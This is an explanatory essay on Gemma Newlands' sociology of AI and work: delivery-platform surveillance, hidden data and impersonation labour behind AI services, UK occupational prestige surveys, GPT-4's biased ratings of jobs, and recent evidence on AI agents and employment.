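# Gemma Newlands on AI, work and worker agency

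## Who is Gemma Newlands, and where are these views set out?

Gemma Newlands is an organisational sociologist who studies how artificial intelligence affects work. Newlands writes about the software that platforms and employers use to direct and watch workers, the human labour that goes into products sold as AI, and the status people give to jobs in the digital economy. Newlands is Assistant Professor in the Sociology of Societal Digitalization at the University of Zurich and holds a professorship in its Digital Society Initiative.

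According to the University of Zurich's *Gemma Newlands* page, Newlands holds two master's degrees from Oxford and worked from 2016 to 2022 at the Nordic Centre for Internet and Society, a research centre at BI Norwegian Business School, first as a research assistant and then as a doctoral researcher. Newlands received a doctorate from the University of Amsterdam in 2023. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Gemma Newlands* page lists a post as Departmental Research Lecturer in AI and Work from September 2022 to December 2025. Newlands began teaching in Zurich in spring 2026 with a course on digital society, according to the University of Zurich department's announcement, *Welcome Gemma Newlands*.

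### What a sociologist asks about AI and jobs

Much of the public argument about AI and work is about how many jobs will be lost. A 2024 publication from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, estimated that 2.3% of employment, or 75 million jobs, was at risk of automation by generative AI. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a report on gig workers in India, repeats the figure. Forecasters usually reach such a number by splitting occupations into tasks, judging how many of the tasks software could do, and adding up the people in the most exposed occupations. The 2024 figure is dated because the models have improved a great deal, but a newer one would also leave out people who keep their jobs.

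Newlands is mostly interested in the people who keep their jobs. Suppose a restaurant replaces its couriers' supervisor with an app. At most one job is lost, and the couriers still deliver the food, but much changes for them, including who notices whether they worked well and who listens when something goes wrong.

At BI Norwegian Business School, Newlands led a strand of research on this subject, titled "Recognition, Reification, and Human Dignity in the On-Demand Economy" (reification here means treating a person as a thing). The project description, in the school's *Future ways of working in the digital economy*, sets out three ways a platform can separate people at work. A company that relies too heavily on algorithmic surveillance, or monitoring by software rather than a person, may end up managing the worker's digital record while knowing little about the worker's body or surroundings.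 Workers receive feedback as automated messages and, without a middle manager, have few people with whom to discuss grievances or ambitions. A client may be unable to tell whether a person or an AI system did the work. The description also recognises benefits, since workers can use the same technology to chat, share knowledge and form their own communities.

This led to the project's research questions, which even an accurate forecast of job losses could not answer: how workers experience recognition when a platform mediates it, how they experience it when it comes from software, and what happens to it when nobody can see whether the worker is human.

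Research by others suggests that the difference between AI and human managers matters, though not all of it supports critics of these systems. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, that assigned participants either an AI or a human manager. The researchers found no significant difference in performance, motivation, perceived fairness, or willingness to continue. But the same review reports that people consistently see themselves as having lower social status when an algorithm manages them, because they take it as a sign that the work is simple. An employer who measured only output would miss this effect. Results from short online tasks also may not fully carry over to a job that somebody holds for years.

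Newlands and two regular collaborators distinguish between the disciplines in much the same way. In *Assessing Occupations Through Artificial Intelligence*, Lutz, Gmyrek and Newlands (2024) acknowledge the research into which jobs language models might replace or augment, then turn to the sociological question of how these models affect people's judgements of what a job is worth.

### The working vocabulary

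Gig work means short-term jobs that a digital platform assigns. The BI project description lists four usual features: irregular schedules, workers who supply some or all of the equipment, pay by the piece, and a platform that arranges the work. Someone who logs in to a food-delivery app on a Friday evening, rides their own bicycle and earns a fee for each delivery fits all four. Standard work is stable, continuous, full-time employment with one employer, such as a restaurant cook's full-time job on a permanent contract.

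Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a manager's tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, gives the examples of sifting CVs, tracking drivers by GPS, evaluating workers through ratings and scheduling shifts. On a delivery platform, one app may do nearly all of this, while a supermarket may use software only to draw up the rota and leave the rest to a human supervisor. Because the practice is older than generative AI, it typically involves scheduling or rating software rather than a chatbot.

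A rating system is also a good example of what sociologists call "sociotechnical", meaning something shaped by both technology and the people and organisations that use it. The software averages the stars, but someone at the platform chose to collect them and set the average below which a courier loses the account, and customers decide how many stars to give a late delivery. A courier who says "the algorithm fired me" leaves out most of the people involved. The term matters for Newlands' argument because it keeps responsibility with organisations, which could have set up the same software differently.

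AI-as-a-Service is AI that a vendor sells on demand, usually through the cloud. An insurer might rent speech recognition from Amazon or Microsoft to transcribe its phone calls without employing anyone who built or trained the system. In *Lifting the curtain* (2021), Newlands argues that this distance between the makers and users of AI can hide how much human effort the service needs.

### Couriers, companies and the public

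Newlands's doctoral thesis is the best guide to how the publications fit together. *In the eye of the beholder: Ascribing value to work in the digital economy* (2023), for which Amsterdam awarded the doctorate on 22 June 2023, is 200 pages long and consists of six self-standing articles. Newlands treats the value of a job as something that people ascribe to it, so the courier, the platform and the public may each value the same delivery differently. In the abstract, Newlands describes work as becoming "more technical and less human(e)" and sorts the research into micro, meso and macro levels. The abstract does not include the six articles' titles, but their subjects closely match what Newlands published between 2020 and 2024.

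At the micro level, Newlands interviewed app-based food couriers in Norway and Sweden about whether they felt recognised at work and about their perceived employability, meaning how they saw their chances of getting another job. Newlands is the sole author of two 2022 articles on these subjects: *Anthropotropism*, in the journal *Sociology*, and *'This isn't forever for me'*, in *Environment and Planning A*. Such interviews are good evidence of how the work feels and how couriers explain their situation, but they can't show how common a feeling is among couriers in general. Norway and Sweden are also not typical labour markets.

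The meso level concerns how companies "surveil, measure and advertise" the people they depend on. *Algorithmic Surveillance in the Gig Economy* (2020) is about what platforms see and fail to see of their couriers, and *Lifting the curtain* is about what AI vendors tell their clients about the labour behind a service. Newlands wrote both alone, and both are mainly conceptual. They use a theory, or existing literature and published cases, to explain how something works. Readers can test the reasoning, but neither article measures how many companies behave in the way described. A third article, *Algorithmic management in a work context* (2021), is joint work with the information scientist Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi and others.

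At the macro level, Newlands switches to large surveys to study how society ranks occupations. Newlands and Lutz (2024), in *Mapping the prestige and social value of occupations in the digital economy*, distinguish occupational prestige, the social standing that people give an occupation, from occupational social value, how valuable to society they judge it to be. Ordinary talk about "good jobs" conflates the two. Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands (2024), in *A technological construction of society*, an ILO working paper, compare GPT-4's ratings of occupations with those of people in the United Kingdom. Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands (2025) published the journal version in the *British Journal of Industrial Relations*. All of this is joint work, apart from its place in the thesis.

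### The rest of the record

These articles are a minority of Newlands' papers. Rankless' *Gemma Newlands*, an automatically compiled index, counts 37 papers and displays 20 of them, from 2017 to 2024. Newlands is the only author of four of the 20, all published from 2020 to 2022 and all about couriers or companies. Christoph Lutz of BI co-wrote at least twelve. Claims about couriers or AI vendors are likely to be Newlands' own, but claims about how society ranks jobs come from work with several authors, so it is worth checking which paper a view comes from. The two most-cited papers on the list are the surveillance article, with 225 citations, and the joint article on algorithmic management, with 187.

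The earlier papers are mostly about the "sharing economy", in which private individuals rent out rooms or offer rides through a platform. With Lutz and Christian Fieseler, Newlands wrote about how ratings shape consumers' behaviour, how providers schedule their time and how they might act collectively. Several of her later themes already appear in this work, applied to hosts and drivers. Some of her other papers are less closely related, such as a survey of British parents who post pictures of their children on Instagram. She has also co-written work on online freelancers and on barriers to crowdwork (small paid tasks done online) in India and the United States. A bibliography of computer-science authors, *Gemma Newlands*, also lists a 2022 article on "hybrid intelligence", the idea that people and AI systems can augment one another.

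That last theme has since become central to Newlands' work. Newlands' stated project at Oxford was on the sustainability of AI production, drawing on supply-chain theory and critical data studies, a field that examines the power relations in how organisations collect and use data. The Oxford Internet Institute's one-sentence description of the project gives no findings. In Zurich, Newlands leads a team on "human-AI hybridity" at work, with an interest in augmentation, transparency and time trade-offs.

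A planned study illustrates this. The University of Zurich's *MSCA Doctoral Position on Balancing Individual AI-Augmentation with Organisational Stability*, a 2026 advertisement that lists Newlands as the contact, is for a three-year project starting in January 2027 on employees who build their own prompt libraries, automations and AI agents before their employer has agreed any rules. Such tools may make one person faster but leave colleagues unable to reproduce the work, check a decision or take over when that person leaves. The doctoral researcher will follow cases over time through observation, digital diaries and interviews, and will compare what employees improvise with what management rolls out. Unlike the courier, who works under software that a company chose, these employees choose their own, and the company has trouble seeing what it does.

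The advertisement also defines human agency as being able in practice to understand AI-supported decisions, exercise judgement, question outputs and influence how work is organised. The European training network behind the project wrote this definition, so quoting it as Newlands' own would be inaccurate. It describes fairly well what the couriers in the earlier research lacked.

There is little material outside the journals. The BI project page lists five talks from 2019, which were given at conferences in Washington, Paris and New Orleans and in a guest lecture at the University of Twente. One, on algorithmic surveillance, won a best student paper award from the International Communication Association and has the same title as the 2020 article. Three others, including the Twente lecture, used the term "pseudo-AI" in their titles, meaning human work that passes as the work of an AI system.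 Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands presented their comparison of human and GPT-4 ratings to internet researchers in Sheffield in autumn 2024.

BI Norwegian Business School's *How artificial is artificial intelligence, really?* (14 January 2022) is the only piece that quotes Newlands directly. Its two quotes are about the people who prepare, check and sometimes impersonate AI, and the poor pay for such work. The rest is the school's summary, including some of the sharper claims about vendors' motives. A second popular article on the same website, Lutz's *Digital avatars for different professions* (2024), explains the GPT-4 study and is also not a statement by Newlands.

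Newlands has made no known public statement on AI alignment or catastrophic risk from AI. The closest is a passage in the ILO working paper, where Gmyrek and colleagues warn of bias, of "contextual misalignment" and of opaque AI ratings of occupations feeding back into working life. Misalignment there means that a model's judgements fit badly with their human setting, not that an AI system pursues its own goals.

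A newer statement of Newlands' views is due within days. The University of Zurich's *Inaugural Lecture by Prof. Dr. Gemma Newlands on Monday, December 7* (2026) announces a public lecture on "The Social Penalties of Human Augmentation", which will be livestreamed, with a recording available afterwards.

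## Why is the human labour behind AI hidden, and how is such work valued?

An insurer that rents speech recognition from a cloud company rarely knows who recorded the voices that trained the system or who corrects its mistakes. The vendor usually knows more, and in *Lifting the curtain* Newlands explains what vendors choose to tell their clients and why. The following outline is based on the article's abstract and BI Norwegian Business School's 2022 summary of it.

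### What vendors hide and what they have to show

According to Newlands, clients cannot see how, where and for whom a vendor produced an AI service. This information becomes a commercially valuable secret, which vendors release when it suits them. Newlands also points out that people fill gaps in AI services. Whether a client hears about these people depends largely on whether the vendor pays them.

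Vendors regularly keep work they pay for in what Newlands calls the organisational "backstage". This work includes preparing data, checking outputs and AI impersonation, in which people do a task that the customer believes an AI system is doing. Newlands gave the business school the example of home assistants. Contracted workers listen to recordings of conversations with devices such as the Amazon Echo to check how well the software performed. The owner hears only the device's reply and has no reason to suspect that a person might listen to the recording. This makes the product look more automatic than it is, which Newlands argues feeds the wider story that AI runs by itself.

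The vendor has less choice about disclosing the human work when the client's own staff must do some of it. Suppose the insurer's transcripts keep garbling the names of its policies. Someone at the insurer has to collect recordings, correct the transcripts and send them back, and will want to know why. The vendor must then admit that the system was not trained on these names and will not learn them without help. Yet the vendor won the contract by promising to save the insurer's staff time, and it wants the contract renewed. Newlands calls this paradoxical, because the vendor has to keep up the hype while stressing how limited the product is.

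Newlands names two harms in the BI article: most data work is done in low-income countries for poor pay, and hiding it makes it hard to tell human achievement from technical achievement. The school's summary adds that users cannot hold anyone accountable for work they do not know about, and that hiding the work lets vendors avoid awkward conversations about privacy. Customers who find out may be dissatisfied, and consumer protection agencies may take an interest. The workers may lose pay, prestige and recognition.

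### Who does this work

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville had described the same three kinds of work a year earlier in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (2020). In France in 2017 and 2018, they studied "micro-workers", who do small paid tasks online. Their evidence included 908 questionnaires from one French platform and interviews with workers, clients and platform owners.

Preparation covers producing data and labelling it. Some workers recorded themselves asking a virtual assistant about the weather in five different ways. Others marked the tomatoes in photographs of salads. A teacher who did this in her spare time worked out that it was for a nutrition app and found it silly but adequately paid. An unemployed 25-year-old had no idea why anyone would want it done. Clients often know little about the workers, many of whom know equally little about the product.

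Tubaro and colleagues illustrate verification with a transcriber who spent six months working on the French version of a virtual assistant. She listened to clips of 3 to 15 seconds, compared them with the software's transcripts and corrected any errors. The assistant was already on sale and working, so she was not doing the assistant's work herself.

When the founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up, launched an assistant that arranged meetings by email, they impersonated it for eight months, answering every request themselves. They used what they learned to write the software, and human operators still approved each reply afterwards.

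Tubaro and colleagues studied where AI companies need people and whether that need will last, while Newlands studied what clients learn about those people. Together, their work shows that the visibility of human labour depends on who is buying. Lionbridge, which supplied data workers to AI companies, openly sold "machine intelligence, powered by humans", because its customers wanted human work. The same workers can be hidden from the next customer when the AI company sells a finished service. The platforms said much less about verification and impersonation, since clients who discovered people doing this work might feel deceived.

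The full supply chain is longer. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) uses ChatGPT as an example to divide it into four parts: infrastructure, which runs from mines to data centres; preparation, which includes data work and model development; deployment; and electronic waste. The vendors Newlands discusses belong to deployment, where many sell products that use another company's model. Such a vendor may never have learned who labelled the data, in which case it isn't hiding that information.

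Muldoon and colleagues cite Newlands on vendors' secrecy, but they also give reasons such as competition, security concerns and the number of suppliers for why these supply chains are hard to trace. The number of suppliers is a weak excuse, since Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, has published a report that traces its tantalum, tin and gold to 259 companies.

### Pay and conditions

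The best-known pay figure comes from a 2023 report in *Time* magazine, cited by Muldoon and colleagues, that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling harmful content. OpenAI had outsourced the work to Sama, a data-labelling company, and used the labelled content to make its models less toxic. The figure comes from a single contract several years ago, so it can't be generalised to all data workers in 2026.

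Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, reports that few data workers are formally employees. Most find work through platforms that treat them as independent providers, typically with no job security or social protection. Employee status alone may not fix this, since Tubaro reports bleak conditions at conventional outsourcing firms too. AI companies that outsource the work take no responsibility for wages, and their suppliers compete on price, often in countries where labour is cheap, such as India, Kenya and Venezuela. Tubaro argues that conditions are so poor that workers' families and local employers bear part of the cost.

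The price of data work depends on the task. At the time of the 2020 study, clients paid one or two cents to have an image categorised, less than ten cents for a box around an object, and a few dollars for an outline accurate to the pixel. These are clients' prices, so workers received less. Tubaro also cites a market-research estimate that clients spent $3.77 billion on such services in 2024 and will spend $17.1 billion in 2030. If that is roughly right, demand is growing quickly, but the estimate does not show how much of the money reaches workers.

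### Does a hidden worker mean that the AI is fake?

Sometimes people do the work that a company claims is automated. An intern told Tubaro and colleagues about a start-up that claimed to recommend luxury holidays automatically, using customers' social media. It did no machine learning and sent all the work to people in Madagascar.

It is harder to say how common this is. In 2019, the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed more than 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe and found evidence of AI that matched the company's pitch in about 60%. Newspapers reported that the other 40% did not use AI, but even if that is true, many of them may have been selling ordinary software rather than hiding human workers.

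In other cases the AI did most of the work. In May 2019, people placed up to a quarter of the calls made by Google Duplex, an assistant that phoned restaurants to book tables. Julie Desk's founders said that their software got 80% of the work right and that operators corrected the rest. The company had oversold how independently the product worked, but a client who learned about the operators would have been wrong to conclude that there was no AI. Tubaro and colleagues also point out that impersonation need not involve deceit, as Amazon openly advertised its Mechanical Turk marketplace as "artificial artificial intelligence".

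Human labour can also make a model capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, and training then steers the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. Muldoon and colleagues report that this is thought to have made a decisive difference to ChatGPT, and that companies outsource much of the ranking to poorly paid workers. That companies rely on these workers is therefore not evidence that today's much stronger models are weak.

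That technique is also a partial test of the 2020 article's argument that AI would always need human workers. Tubaro and colleagues thought then that reinforcement learning was useful only in narrow areas such as games. They were wrong about that, but its new use created more work for people, as their broader argument would predict. I am less confident that the argument holds for impersonation.

They expected it to last as long as people could do some tasks more cheaply than software, which is becoming less true of jobs like arranging meetings by email.

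BI's summary attributes the secrecy to attracting funding and avoiding uncomfortable questions, but vendors may also not want rivals to know which contractors they use or what they pay. Newlands' argument is compatible with this, because it treats disclosure as a commercial decision throughout. Ordinary confidentiality covers a supplier's name and prices, but it is a poor reason for not telling the owners of a home assistant that a stranger may listen to their recordings.

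### How the British public rates jobs

Hidden workers are said to lose prestige and recognition, which raises the question of how people judge digital jobs. In *Occupational Prestige and Occupational Social Value in the United Kingdom*, Newlands and Lutz (2024) published scores for 576 job titles, based on answers from 2,429 people.

The researchers ran the surveys in March 2022 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Lutz and colleagues describe how Prolific selected participants to match the UK population by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants scored job titles with a slider from 0 to 100. One group of 1,219 people rated prestige and a separate group of 1,210 rated social value, so that nobody's view of one could influence their view of the other. The researchers deliberately left both terms undefined to avoid steering people, so two respondents may have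 understood "social value" differently.

Prestige and social value turned out to be related but distinct. Highly educated occupations came top and stigmatised or illicit ones came bottom. DL News' *Brits rank crypto traders near escorts in usefulness to society* reports some of the social value scores:

| Occupation | Social value (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Doctor | 83.6 |
| Nurse | 76.7 |
| Fitness influencer | 28.2 |
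| Cryptocurrency trader | 27.9 |
| Escort | 27.7 |
| Fashion influencer | 26.6 |
| Cryptocurrency miner | 26.6 |
| Travel influencer | 22.4 |
| Online pornographic content creator | 17.1 |

Respondents disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. The standard deviation for cryptocurrency traders, which measures how far individual answers spread around the average, was 26.35, one of the highest in the data. Lutz told DL News that many people confused traders with cryptocurrency miners, whose computers keep the network secure. Some respondents evidently didn't understand the job they were rating.

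In their second article, Newlands and Lutz studied 76 occupations in the digital economy, including couriers and influencers. These occupations had modest prestige, and people thought them less valuable to society than comparable non-digital jobs. Younger people and ethnic minorities rated them more favourably, and scores varied widely between groups of digital jobs.

The surveys did not test whether digital jobs score badly because people cannot see the work, an explanation that would support Newlands' argument. Influencers are evidence against it, since they work in public and still score very low. Novelty, bad press or doubt about whether the work is useful could each explain the low scores. The surveys also took place eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and opinions of jobs that involve AI may have changed since.

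### How GPT-4 rated the same jobs

Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands then put the same titles to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They added four roles that are not occupations, such as student and retiree, for a total of 580. They told the model it was answering a UK survey and asked it to respond as an average resident would, taking the country's diversity into account, with a single score from 0 to 100. They ran the whole list 50 times.

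Lutz and colleagues report that the results closely tracked the human ratings, with correlations mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Squaring these correlations shows that the two sets of scores share between about half and four fifths of their variation.

Scores can be wrong even when the correlation is high. If GPT-4 had scored every job exactly 20 points above its human score, the correlation would have been perfect. GPT-4 did score jobs too high across the board, so the researchers converted each score to a z-score, z = (x − m) / s, where x is the job's score, m is the average for all jobs and s is the standard deviation. They then looked at jobs whose human and GPT-4 z-scores differed by more than 0.5.

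Many of the jobs that GPT-4 rated differently from people were new digital jobs or, as Gmyrek and colleagues found, stigmatised or illicit ones. *How does Artificial Intelligence understand the prestige and social value* (Lutz, 2024) reports that GPT-4 put the social value of email marketers and online video creators at about 60, while people put it at about 28. GPT-4 also rated chatbot conversation trainers, whose work is close to data work, more than 30 points higher than people did. Its ratings were much closer to people's for managers, technicians and elementary occupations such as office cleaner. This is plausibly because people have written about the standing of bank managers and cleaners for decades, while much of the text about email marketing comes from people who sell it.

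GPT-4's scores were closest to those of white men and women over 25 and furthest from those of non-white men of all ages and non-white women over 55. The authors connect this with historical biases in the data such models learn from. The prompt may also have contributed, because a request for the average view in a mostly white country will tend to produce the majority's view. Running the prompt 50 times shows how consistent the model is, but it cannot replace asking more than a thousand different people.

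The authors conclude that a model can help researchers study opinion but cannot fully replace surveys. Their policy concern is the use of such ratings outside research. Sociologists have long argued that society shapes technology, and the phrase "technological construction of society" in the article's title reverses this to suggest that technology shapes society. If a careers service used GPT-4 to advise school leavers, the advice would present email marketing as about twice as valuable to society as the public thinks it is, and some school leavers might choose their careers accordingly. The authors therefore want rules for how such tools are used in working life.

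These findings concern a model from 2023, and newer studies have tested related questions without repeating the comparison. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had five open-weight models answer questions from international values surveys as an accountant, a nurse and other workers. The answers shifted with the occupation but generally stayed within a Western-leaning range. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that models understate how much well-being varies between people but largely preserve its relationship to social and economic position. Similarly, GPT-4 got the broad ordering of jobs right but was less reliable on the detail.

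*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared how people and models judged a person in a scenario that featured a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker, and its results are less reassuring. Occupation explained about 1% of the variation in people's judgements, which was not statistically significant, but 23% for GPT-4o and 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two models also differed in which occupation they condemned most. The study tested moral judgement rather than prestige, and both models are now old, but it shows that a model can attach far more weight to someone's job than people do. Repeating the 580-job comparison with a current model would show whether that has changed, though it would also need a new survey of the public.

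## Does AI replace workers or change how they are managed?

Newlands's *Algorithmic Surveillance in the Gig Economy* (published online in 2020 and in print in May 2021) examines how platforms monitor food couriers. Research on workplace surveillance had traditionally assumed one observer and one worker, both human. On delivery platforms, software monitors the couriers and may also make the decisions that follow.

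### What a delivery app knows about a delivery

Newlands explains what this software captures using the work of Henri Lefebvre, a French philosopher who argued in 1974 that societies produce the spaces they live in. Lefebvre distinguished three aspects of space. Conceived space is space as planners and mapmakers represent it. Perceived space is physical space as people use it in their daily routines. Lived space is space as people experience it, including the feelings and memories they attach to it. For example, a council's plan of a park may show a paved path around the lawn, while walkers have worn a shortcut across the grass that some of them are afraid to use after dark.

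Newlands argues that delivery platforms rely on conceived space, in this case a virtual city they build from captured data, and neglect the perceived and lived space that the courier's body occupies. Delivery suits this approach because every job has a clear start and end that an app can time.

In an invented example, an app predicts that a delivery will take 8 minutes, but it takes 17. The prediction leaves out the 4 minutes the courier queues at the restaurant, the 2 minutes lost riding in heavy rain, and the 3 minutes spent on the stairs of a building with a broken lift.

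| What happens | What the system records |
|---|---|
| The courier queues at the restaurant | Phone stationary for 4 minutes |
| Rain slows the ride | Speed below average |
| The courier climbs five floors | Phone stationary at the customer's address for 3 minutes |
| The courier hands over the food | Delivered 9 minutes late |
| The customer is annoyed that the food is cold | Two stars out of five |

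Every entry is accurate, but a courier who had stopped twice to chat with friends would have the same record. A dispatcher could have looked out of the window or asked the courier what had happened. If the platform offers fewer orders to couriers with low scores, this courier loses income because of a queue, the weather and a lift.

The extent of the neglect varies. An app that learned its predictions from past deliveries would already allow for ordinary queues and stairs, and a better model would make fewer bad predictions, but neither could show why a particular delivery was late. Some of the missing information would be easy to get, since platforms can buy weather data and restaurants could report when the food was ready. A platform that leaves this information out of a courier's score is deciding who is held responsible for delays. Collecting everything, however, might require tracking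 couriers even more closely, for example to confirm that they had to climb stairs. A current language model could read a courier's explanation and check it against the weather, but the platform would have to let the explanation change the score.

Recent reporting on couriers is consistent with Newlands' argument but does not prove it. *How food delivery platforms are reshaping cities* (2026), from the Swedish Environmental Research Institute (IVL), describes many couriers as having limited control over their income, schedules and safety, and no access to toilets, rest areas or charging points. A platform that tracks couriers as dots on a map may overlook these physical needs, but it could also know about them and decline to pay for them. *The algorithmic panopticon at Deliveroo* (Woodcock, 2020) describes a business model that pushes costs and risks onto workers.

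*Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025) applies the idea beyond delivery, to online crowdwork. It treats "decontextualization", or the loss of context, as a key influence on whether workers comply with algorithmic surveillance, alter it or resist it.

### Who decides what the software is for

In *Algorithmic management in a work context*, Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues (2021) widen the question from couriers to employees in general. They start from the observation that algorithms have no purpose of their own. Someone has to define the objective, supply the organisation's data, and choose which tasks the software will take over and which it will only assist with. A manager can still treat the output as advice, so letting the software act on its own recommendations is a further choice.

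In this sociotechnical view, technology still matters because software makes possible some kinds of control that were previously too laborious. But an organisation's habits shape how it uses them. Amazon, for example, scrapped a recruiting tool that did not rank applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and would have continued the bias in the industry's past hiring.

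Blaming the software can also hide a human decision. When Stanford's medical centre gave administrators priority over frontline doctors for Covid-19 vaccines, people blamed "the algorithm". Jarrahi and colleagues point out that it was a simple decision tree that a committee had designed.

The claim about purpose needs qualifying for today's AI agents, which plan many of their own intermediate steps. An employer still decides to deploy an agent and what to ask of it, but may not have chosen or foreseen how the agent does the task. The employer can still be responsible in that case, but "the organisation chose this" describes what happened less completely.

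### Why management gains power and managers lose it

In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) had already identified six ways employers use algorithms to control workers. Employers direct people by restricting and recommending what they do, evaluate them by recording and rating their work, and discipline them by rewarding some and replacing others with new workers rather than machines. Assembly lines and company rulebooks also controlled workers, but Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms can cover more of what people do, respond instantly and be harder to understand.

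Jarrahi and colleagues expect established companies to be generally cautious about adopting software that takes over part of a manager's job. Such software either adds to managers' existing powers or reduces them, and managers have a say in what the company adopts. Jarrahi and colleagues observe that adoption is fastest where the software increases managers' power.

Their main example is scheduling in shops. The software predicts demand from past sales, the season and customer numbers, then divides work into shifts to match. This gives managers a justification for shorter shifts at shorter notice. Workers' hours fluctuate, which makes their incomes less stable and increases stress and conflict between work and family. Retailers can do this with data that isn't about the workers, such as using a count of customers entering the shop to shorten a cashier's shift.

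The examples fit the claim, but they don't show whether employers buy these tools to gain power or to save money. A shop might buy scheduling software only to save on wages. A later review, *Algorithmic Management*, cites a representative survey in Spain and Germany that found scheduling was the most common use of algorithmic management. This makes the shop example more typical than it might seem, but it doesn't show why employers buy the software. A proper test would compare tools that save similar amounts of money but differ in whose power they increase.

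Jarrahi and colleagues also argue that the same software can weaken individual managers. Suppose a shop manager has drawn up the rota for ten years and knows who can't work on Tuesdays. Head office then brings in scheduling software, which gives it more control over staffing in every branch. The manager no longer decides who works when, and gradually loses the knowledge that came from doing so. Staff will still bring their complaints to the manager, who can do less about them.

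There is some evidence for this loss of judgement. Jarrahi and colleagues cite a study of recruiters who used AI hiring software. It helped them find new groups of candidates and search terms, but they had too little control over its criteria. They ended up just accepting good recommendations, and sometimes missed the chance to develop their own strategies. Another study in the article found that senior managers were keen to bring AI into their work, while middle and front-line managers were less optimistic, roughly as one would expect if the gains go to senior managers.

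Managers can lose still more control when their software comes from an outside supplier. A platform such as Uber writes most of its own algorithms and can adjust them continually, but an ordinary company often rents its software from a cloud vendor, so its managers may be unable to change the system or find out how it works.

Jarrahi and colleagues accept that software for filtering CVs or scheduling can help managers cope with too much data, streamline the work and improve the jobs of those involved. But they object that the people subject to these systems seldom have much say in them.

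### Why couriers are a poor guide to other workers

Most research on algorithmic management in 2021 was about gig work, and Jarrahi and colleagues warn against applying its findings directly to standard work. Deliveroo started with an app rather than replacing existing supervisors with one. An insurer or supermarket that buys similar software already has managers, contracts, promotion routes and old grievances, and the software has to fit in with them. It will often take over only a few managerial tasks, partly because such systems are expensive and the returns uncertain.

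Later research supports the warning. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) followed negotiations at a logistics company between managers, engineers, data scientists and workers as they set goals, produced data and analysed it. The researchers concluded that the politics of algorithmic management in conventional workplaces differ significantly from those on platforms.

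The contrast is less sharp than platform work makes it seem, however. *Algorithmic Management* describes three levels of automation: systems that involve a human manager when needed, systems that run without one, and systems that a manager cannot override. Most cases belong to the first level, and ride-hailing is a rare example of the second. A courier whose only boss is an app is therefore an extreme case, and researchers have documented human supervisors and team leaders even in platform delivery.

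The same review describes a comparison of wearable devices in different workplaces, which is the best evidence here that the technology alone does not determine the result. In labour-intensive workplaces where workers had little bargaining power, the devices led to staff cuts, standardised tasks and fewer decisions for workers. Where workers had strong bargaining power, the standardisation made the work less intense. These were short-term findings, and the review notes that research outside platforms is still largely about warehouses, with only a few studies of factories and shops, so the findings may not hold for an accountancy firm.

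### What much stronger AI changes

Jarrahi and colleagues wrote that machine learning could replace "discrete managerial tasks", that retailers were using customer data to automate services and even replace workers, and that algorithmic management might lead to cost-cutting and then to job cuts. But they wanted researchers to move on from asking who would lose their job to asking how people and algorithms share work and contest each other's decisions. They acknowledged that most available research concerned older, rule-based systems, because the use of deep learning in traditional organisations was still "embryonic".

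That admission matters now because current AI agents can also do the work itself. The software in their article mostly did parts of a manager's job, such as allocating shifts or rating staff, while people did the work. The Remote Labor Index measures what agents can do by giving them freelance projects that clients had paid for and counting how often judges find the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

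An agent that completes two in five such projects to a professional standard can replace a freelancer on those projects, but this does not mean employers will cut two in five jobs. A freelance project has a brief and a finished product, whereas much of an ordinary job is working out what needs doing or being there when something goes wrong.

Employers must also choose to use the AI that is available. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual measures of occupations' exposure to AI because they show whether software could do a task but ignore the economic, legal and social reasons an employer might not use it. The paper reports productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. Gains were generally lower in natural experiments, where researchers study changes they did not set up. Traditional companies often reorganised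 very little even when individual employees became more productive, while open-source software projects changed faster. This agrees with the 2021 article's description of organisations as slow and political, although the delay may be shorter when the software is much better.

The effect on jobs also depends on customer demand, which a capability score doesn't measure. If AI halves the price of a translation and clients order three times as many, translators who check the output may have more work than before, but they will probably have less if clients order the same number.

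The employment evidence in the review is uneven:

- On online freelance markets, demand for easily substituted skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50%, while demand for AI-related work rose.
- US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of employees aged 22 to 25 by 13%.
- In Denmark, the economic effects were smaller than 1%.

The difference between standard and gig work helps to explain this pattern. A client who no longer needs a freelance translator stops placing orders. A company with employees can hire fewer beginners and keep everyone else, so the first people affected may be beginners who are never hired. Denmark's result might reflect its labour-market institutions, slower adoption or both. The result is weak evidence about the present because the review dates from September 2025, a month before the best agent scored 2.5% on the freelance test.

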